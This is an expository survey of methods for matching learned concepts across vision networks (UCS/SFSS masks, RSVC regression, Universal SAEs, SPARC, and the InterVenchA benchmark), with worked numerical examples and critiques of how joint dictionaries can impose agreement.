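In their comparison of the object detectors YOLOv5s, SSD and Faster R-CNN, Mikriukov and colleagues match concepts by where they appear in an image. They extract concepts from a layer of each network with ICE, which gives a coarse map of each concept's strength across the image. They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to a common size and mark every pixel above a threshold. The similarity of concept $i$ in one network and concept $j$ in the other is the average overlap of their masks over $N$ test images:

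$$\mathrm{UCS}_{i,j}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{|M_i^k\cap M_j^k|}{|M_i^k\cup M_j^k|},$$

where $M_i^k$ is the set of pixels that concept $i$ marks in image $k$. (UCS stands for unsupervised concept similarity.)

In an image with only five positions, a "hair" concept might have strengths of 1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 in one network and 1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 in the other. At a threshold of 0.25, the value Mikriukov and colleagues used, the first network marks three positions and the second marks four. They share three, so the overlap is 3/4 = 0.75. At 0.35, both networks mark the same two positions, and the overlap rises to 1. At 0.5, the first network marks two positions and the second marks only one of them, so the overlap drops to 0.5.

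The real results also depended on the threshold. Between YOLOv5s and SSD, the matches for "upper face" and "lower face" changed least. A match that persists across several thresholds is better evidence than a high value at one threshold.

On celebrity faces from CelebA, with five concepts per layer, Mikriukov and colleagues found that the concepts matched one-to-one across all three detectors: hair, upper face, lower face, neck and background. The concepts matched much less well on photographs of people from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes on which all three detectors had been trained. With ten concepts per layer, "legs", "head" and "background" matched, but some concepts were impossible to interpret and some had no counterpart. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend using images with similar content, but the conclusion then applies only to such images.

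The result for faces should also be treated with some caution. Mikriukov and colleagues inspected many layers and picked the ones whose concepts matched best, which tends to make the networks appear more alike. Choosing the layers on half of the photographs and measuring the overlap on the other half would be fairer. Celebrity portraits tend to have hair at the top, so two concepts could overlap well just because both mark that part of the picture. Comparing one network's mask for a photograph with the other's mask for a different photograph would show how much overlap comes from position alone.

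Overlap also depends on mask size. If two unrelated masks each cover a random half of the image, their expected overlap is about 0.25/0.75 = 0.33. If each covers 80%, it is about 0.67. A high value for "background" is therefore weaker evidence of a match than the same value for "neck".

### Ranking the same images

The second measure from Mikriukov and colleagues starts with named concepts. It trains a CAV for each concept in both layers and computes the cosine similarity between the CAV and the activations of each test image. If two layers represent the concept in a similar way, images close to the CAV in one should be close to it in the other. For layers $a$ and $b$ and $M$ concepts,

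$$\mathrm{SFSS}_{a,b}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{corr}_k\Big(\cos(v_i^a,x_k^a),\;\cos(v_i^b,x_k^b)\Big),$$

where $v_i^a$ is the CAV of concept $i$ in layer $a$, $x_k^a$ is the layer's activation for image $k$, and the Pearson correlation runs over the images. (SFSS stands for supervised feature space similarity.)

If three photographs have similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 to "legs" in one layer, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 in the other, the correlation is 1. The constant difference of 0.1 has no effect, and neither would doubling all the values in one layer. Correlation therefore avoids the problem of different scales, but it doesn't show which network responds more strongly to legs.

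Mikriukov and colleagues made their own concept images by pasting small patches, such as heads or legs, onto random noise. Parts of the face gave higher similarity between layers than parts of the body. But ICE had extracted all the patches from YOLOv5s, so the concepts might suit that network better than the other two. Extracting patches from each network in turn would test this.

### Predicting one network's concepts from another

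Matching concepts in pairs doesn't work when one concept in network A corresponds to several in network B, such as "wheel" in A to "tyre" and "hub" together in B. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona's method, RSVC, handles such cases by predicting each of A's concepts from all of B's activations (*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, 2025).

1. For each class, take the images that either network assigned to it and cut them into patches.
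2. Extract ten concepts from each network with the factorisation used in CRAFT, and record how much of each concept every patch contains.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the amounts of one of A's concepts from B's activations.
4. On the same set of patches, correlate the predicted amounts with the actual ones.

The regression minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{p=1}^{n}\big(a_p^{B}\cdot w-u_p^{A}\big)^2+\lambda\|w\|_1 ,$$

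where $a_p^B$ is network B's activation for patch $p$, $u_p^A$ is the amount of A's concept in that patch, and the last term favours using few channels.

Suppose four patches contain 3, 0, 2 and 1 units of A's "wheel". One channel in B responds to tyres with 2, 0, 1 and 1, and another responds to hubs with 1, 0, 1 and 0. The sum of the two channels matches "wheel" exactly, although neither does alone, so the correlation is 1. The reverse comparison may be lower, because A's "wheel" alone doesn't separate tyres from hubs. RSVC therefore measures both directions.

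Like high CAV accuracy, a high correlation means that B's layer contains the information, whether or not B uses it. Kondapaneni and colleagues also predict each concept from its own network's activations, which gives a baseline for how well the regression can do when the concept is certainly there.

A test of RSVC compared two ResNet-18 CNNs that classified birds, with a small pink square as the planted concept. In the first network's training images, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of the common eider, a species of duck. In the second network's, it appeared on half of the pictures of every species, so it didn't help identify the bird. Both networks were about 34% accurate. The first network developed a concept for the square. The second network's activations predicted that concept with a correlation of about 0, but two other concepts still matched well between the networks.

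As in the analyst's case, the two networks were equally accurate, and RSVC found the difference between them. The case was easy because a pink square looks nothing like a bird and the experimenters had trained one network to ignore the square.

### Do the unmatched concepts matter?

A concept that exists in only one network may have little influence on that network's predictions. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore compared each concept's similarity with its importance, which they measured with integrated gradients. They tested four pairs of networks, including ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, and ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, ViT-S. Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. The ResNets had many poorly matched concepts of little importance, but three of the four pairs also had a few important ones.

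Kondapaneni and colleagues then tested whether the mismatch affected predictions. They replaced the amounts of one concept in network A with amounts predicted from B, rebuilt A's activations and ran A's classifier on them. For comparison, they did the same with amounts predicted from A's own activations, since any regression makes some errors.

Suppose each unit of "stripes" adds 3 to the zebra logit, and the amount of stripes predicted is 1.9 from A but 0.5 from B. Using B's amount instead of A's lowers the logit by (1.9 − 0.5) × 3 = 4.2. If each unit added only 0.1, the same mismatch would lower the logit by 0.14, and the predicted class would probably stay the same.

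In the experiment, poorer matches moved the rebuilt activations further from the baseline, but they changed the class probabilities only if the concept was important enough. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that moderately similar, moderately important concepts account for most of the difference between networks, because their effects add up. An analyst who looks only for concepts unique to one network would miss much of that difference.

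One of the poorly matched concepts came from the class "barbell". In the ResNet-50, it responded mainly to hands and arms lifting a barbell. Predictions from ViT-S overestimated the concept in pictures of weight plates and underestimated it in pictures of people around the equipment. This suggests that the transformer had no separate feature for hands lifting weights. GPT-4o described the same difference when shown two collages of the images, but it relied only on the images, much as a person naming the concept by eye would. Covering the hands in the photographs and running both networks again would be a stronger test.

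The replacement test shows how A would behave if it had only B's information about one concept. The result measures how important that concept is to A, not how much B relies on it.

### One dictionary for several networks

Training a single dictionary on all the networks makes matching unnecessary, because a given entry, such as entry 279, is the same for every network. Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues introduced this approach for vision models in 2025 with Universal Sparse Autoencoders. According to *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025), this method gives each network its own encoder and decoder. Each training step picks one network at random, encodes its activations for an image, and uses the resulting code to rebuild all the networks' activations for that image, so the code has to contain what every network's decoder needs.

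Nothing in this procedure forces the encoders to use the same entries for the same image. SPARC adds that requirement. Its encoders first give every entry a score, and the method adds up the scores across networks and keeps the $k$ highest totals:

$$I=\mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_s h^s,\;k\Big),\qquad z^s_j=\begin{cases}\max(0,h^s_j)& j\in I\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $h^s$ lists the scores from network $s$, and $z^s$ is that network's code. All the networks use the same selected entries, but each has its own values for them. Training also includes a cross-reconstruction loss, which requires each network's code to reconstruct the other networks' activations.

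The experiments used three encoders, none of them a CNN: DINOv2 and the image and text halves of CLIP. The dictionary had 8,192 entries, of which 64 could be active at a time. To test whether an entry meant the same thing in two encoders, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found the 50 examples that activated it most in each and counted their labels. If label $c$ appears $p_c$ times in one list and $q_c$ times in the other, the overlap is

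$$J=\sum_c\min(p_c,q_c)\;\Big/\;\sum_c\max(p_c,q_c).$$

If one list has 40 dogs and 10 horses, and the other has 30 dogs and 20 cats, the overlap is 30/(40 + 10 + 20) = 0.43. These were the averages:

| Method | Shared selection | Cross-reconstruction | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---:|
| SPARC | Yes | Yes | 0.80 |
| SPARC variant | Yes | No | 0.73 |
| SPARC variant | No | Yes | 0.26 |
| SPARC variant | No | No | 0.17 |
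| Universal SAE | No | Yes, from one network at a time | 0.22 |

Part of the gap between 0.80 and 0.22 comes from entries that never activate in one or more encoders. If comparisons involving such entries were counted as zero, the remaining ones average about 0.95 for SPARC and 0.38 for the Universal SAE. The gap is still large, but this was a hard setting for Universal SAEs, whose developers had applied them only to vision models. The Universal SAE rebuilt only 11% of the variation in DINOv2's activations from DINOv2's own code, compared with 69% for SPARC. A dictionary that describes one network so poorly is unlikely to match its concepts well, so 0.22 may be a poor guide to how Universal SAEs perform when trained on more similar networks.

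### Agreement by construction

The table also supports a more serious objection, that SPARC may be imposing much of the agreement it reports. Shared selection alone gives an overlap of 0.73, even when no network's code has to be useful to another.

For example, two networks might share a dictionary with two entries, "stripes" and "grass", only one of which can be active for each image. Network A gives them scores of 5 and 1, while network B gives them 0.5 and 2. Adding the two networks' scores gives 5.5 for "stripes" and 3 for "grass", so "stripes" is active for both networks, although B's scores alone would have selected "grass". If this happens for many images, the images that most activate "stripes" in B will come from a set largely determined by A's scores. Their labels will then overlap with those of A's top images even if B barely represents stripes.

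A search experiment by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues suggests that label overlap is a poor guide to agreement about individual images. They took the code that CLIP's image encoder produced for a picture and looked for the same picture among DINOv2's codes. On Open Images, the collection used in the overlap test, the variant with shared selection but no cross-reconstruction ranked the right picture first 7.8% of the time, despite its overlap of 0.73. The variant with separate selection and cross-reconstruction had an overlap of 0.26 but ranked the right picture first 36.6% of the time, compared with 35.2% for full SPARC. On MS COCO, full SPARC did better than the variant with separate selection (76.2% against 69.4%), so shared selection may still help, but much less than the overlap scores suggest.

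Forcing the networks to share entries can also make the dictionary describe a network less well. CLIP's image code rebuilt 73% of the variation in its own activations with separate selection, but 66% with shared selection. For CLIP's text encoder, the figure fell from 87% to 73%, while for DINOv2 it rose from 7% to 69%. An analyst should report these figures for every network, because the dictionary could leave out a concept that matters to only one of them.

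### Translating activations and sharing concepts

Results like these are hard to compare because "aligned" can mean several things. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, separate two of them. Write $E_A$ for the encoder that turns network A's activations $x_A$ into a concept code, and $D_B$ for the decoder that turns a code into B's activations. For the same image in both networks, the two properties are

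$$\text{Translation: } D_B\big(E_A(x_A)\big)=x_B,\qquad \text{Concept consistency: } E_A(x_A)=E_B(x_B).$$

Translation means that A's code is enough to rebuild B's activations. Concept consistency means that both networks use the same entries in the same amounts.

Codes can translate between networks without being identical. Suppose A's code always records wheels in entry 5 and B's always records them in entry 9, but both decoders have learned that either entry means "wheel". Each code then rebuilds the other network's activations perfectly, yet the two codes have no entry in common. Dhimoila and colleagues argue that Universal SAEs can get stuck in this state because their training optimizes only for translation. Conversely, if the codes are identical and each decoder rebuilds its own network's activations exactly, translation must work too, though real SAEs meet neither condition exactly.

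Both properties can also hold image by image or only in distribution. If A's entry 5 is active for the half of the images with wheels, and B's entry 5 is active for the half with grass, the two entries can have identical statistics over the whole collection and still differ on most images. Matching in distribution is attractive when nobody knows which inputs belong together, but it doesn't determine which of A's concepts corresponds to which of B's.

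### Testing whether concepts transfer

Dhimoila and colleagues built a benchmark, InterVenchA, that scores the two properties separately. One of its tests trains a simple classifier on a few entries of A's dictionary and then applies the same weights to B. Others are interventions, in which the researchers find the entries that carry information about ten ImageNet classes in A, switch off the same entries in B, and check whether B's codes lose the information about those classes but keep it for the others. If 80% of the accuracy on the chosen classes disappears and 90% of the accuracy on the others remains, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

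They trained versions of a coupled SAE (CoSAE) on three vision transformers, each with a different combination of losses in addition to ordinary reconstruction:

| Additional training for | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Concept consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Both, in distribution only | 0.143 | 0.000 |
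| Both in distribution, with 1% of images paired | 0.732 | 0.795 |

Training for one property did not produce the other, so anyone who wants both has to train for both. A high translation score does not imply that entry 279 means the same thing in two networks.

Pairing 1% of the images was enough to fix the failure of matching in distribution, and pairing 0.1% still gave scores of 0.602 and 0.544. Needing so few pairs is most useful for matching pictures with text, where good pairs are scarce. Someone comparing two CNNs can get a pair from every photograph by running it through both. It is less clear why pairing 1% gave a better consistency score than pairing everything (0.795 against 0.619). The distribution losses may have helped, or the fully paired version may have needed different settings.

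Dhimoila and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the benchmark by recruiting eight colleagues and relatives, who made 2,063 choices. Each time, participants saw the images that most activated an entry in one network, then picked the more similar of two sets from the other network. One set came from the same entry and the other from a random one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants chose the same entry 66.5% of the time for matches the benchmark rated good, 58.6% for those it rated bad, and 51.7% for SAEs trained without any alignment.

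The odds of choosing the same entry were 1.50 times as high for good matches as for bad ones, and 2.75 times as high for good matches as for the unaligned SAEs, after adjusting for differences between participants and concepts. The benchmark's ratings seem to reflect something people can see. But people missed a third of the matches rated as good, even though the alternative was picked at random and should often have been easy to reject.

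### Controls for imposed agreement

One way to check for imposed agreement is to train the networks' encoders together and then test each on its own. Dhimoila and colleagues did this with a crosscoder, an earlier type of joint dictionary that adds the encoders' outputs into one shared code. Its consistency score was 0.794 with the shared code, but fell to 0.000 when each encoder produced a code from its own network alone. The Universal SAE, which always encodes one network at a time, scored 0.435. SPARC wasn't part of this comparison, but its selection step also adds scores across networks, so it needs the same test.

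Planting a difference between two networks tests whether a method reports agreement where there is none. RSVC, which extracts concepts from each network separately, passed this test with the pink square. For joint dictionaries, Dhimoila and colleagues ran an experiment on synthetic data, where they knew which factors two sets of data shared and which belonged to only one. Training for image-by-image translation recovered the shared factors without erasing the private ones. This is encouraging, but the data came from a simple linear process. Their framework also assumes that different networks recover the same underlying concepts, and they acknowledge that it doesn't explicitly model what is specific to one network. Training a joint dictionary on the two pink-square networks would be a good next test.

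Differences between networks also need a control, because two SAEs trained on the same network can learn considerably different concepts. RSVC's same-network baseline measures how much of a mismatch comes from the regression, but it keeps the concept dictionary fixed. An analyst would also have to repeat the concept extraction and check that the unmatched concept appears again.

### Matching presence is easier than matching importance

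None of these studies removes a matched concept from two networks and compares how much their predictions change. The masks of Mikriukov and colleagues show where a concept appears, and SPARC's codes show how strongly each network activates it. RSVC measures importance, but separately in each network. InterVenchA comes closest because it switches off the same entries in different networks, but most of its tests measure the accuracy of a classifier trained on the codes or activations. This accuracy shows what information the entries carry, but the network's own classifier may not use that information.

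With a joint dictionary, an analyst can compare how much each network depends on a concept by computing a removal score for the same entry in each. Suppose "stripes" has an activation of 2 in network A and 4 in network B, but removing it lowers the zebra probability by 0.30 in A and 0.05 in B. A depends on the concept more, despite its lower activation. The activations can't be compared directly, because each network has its own encoder and decoder.

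The two drops would be in the same unit, but they would depend on how well the dictionary reconstructs each network's activations and on whether other entries can compensate for the removed one. The networks must also predict the same classes, as two ImageNet CNNs do. DINOv2 has no class scores of its own, so the test would need an added classifier to include the networks in SPARC's main experiment.
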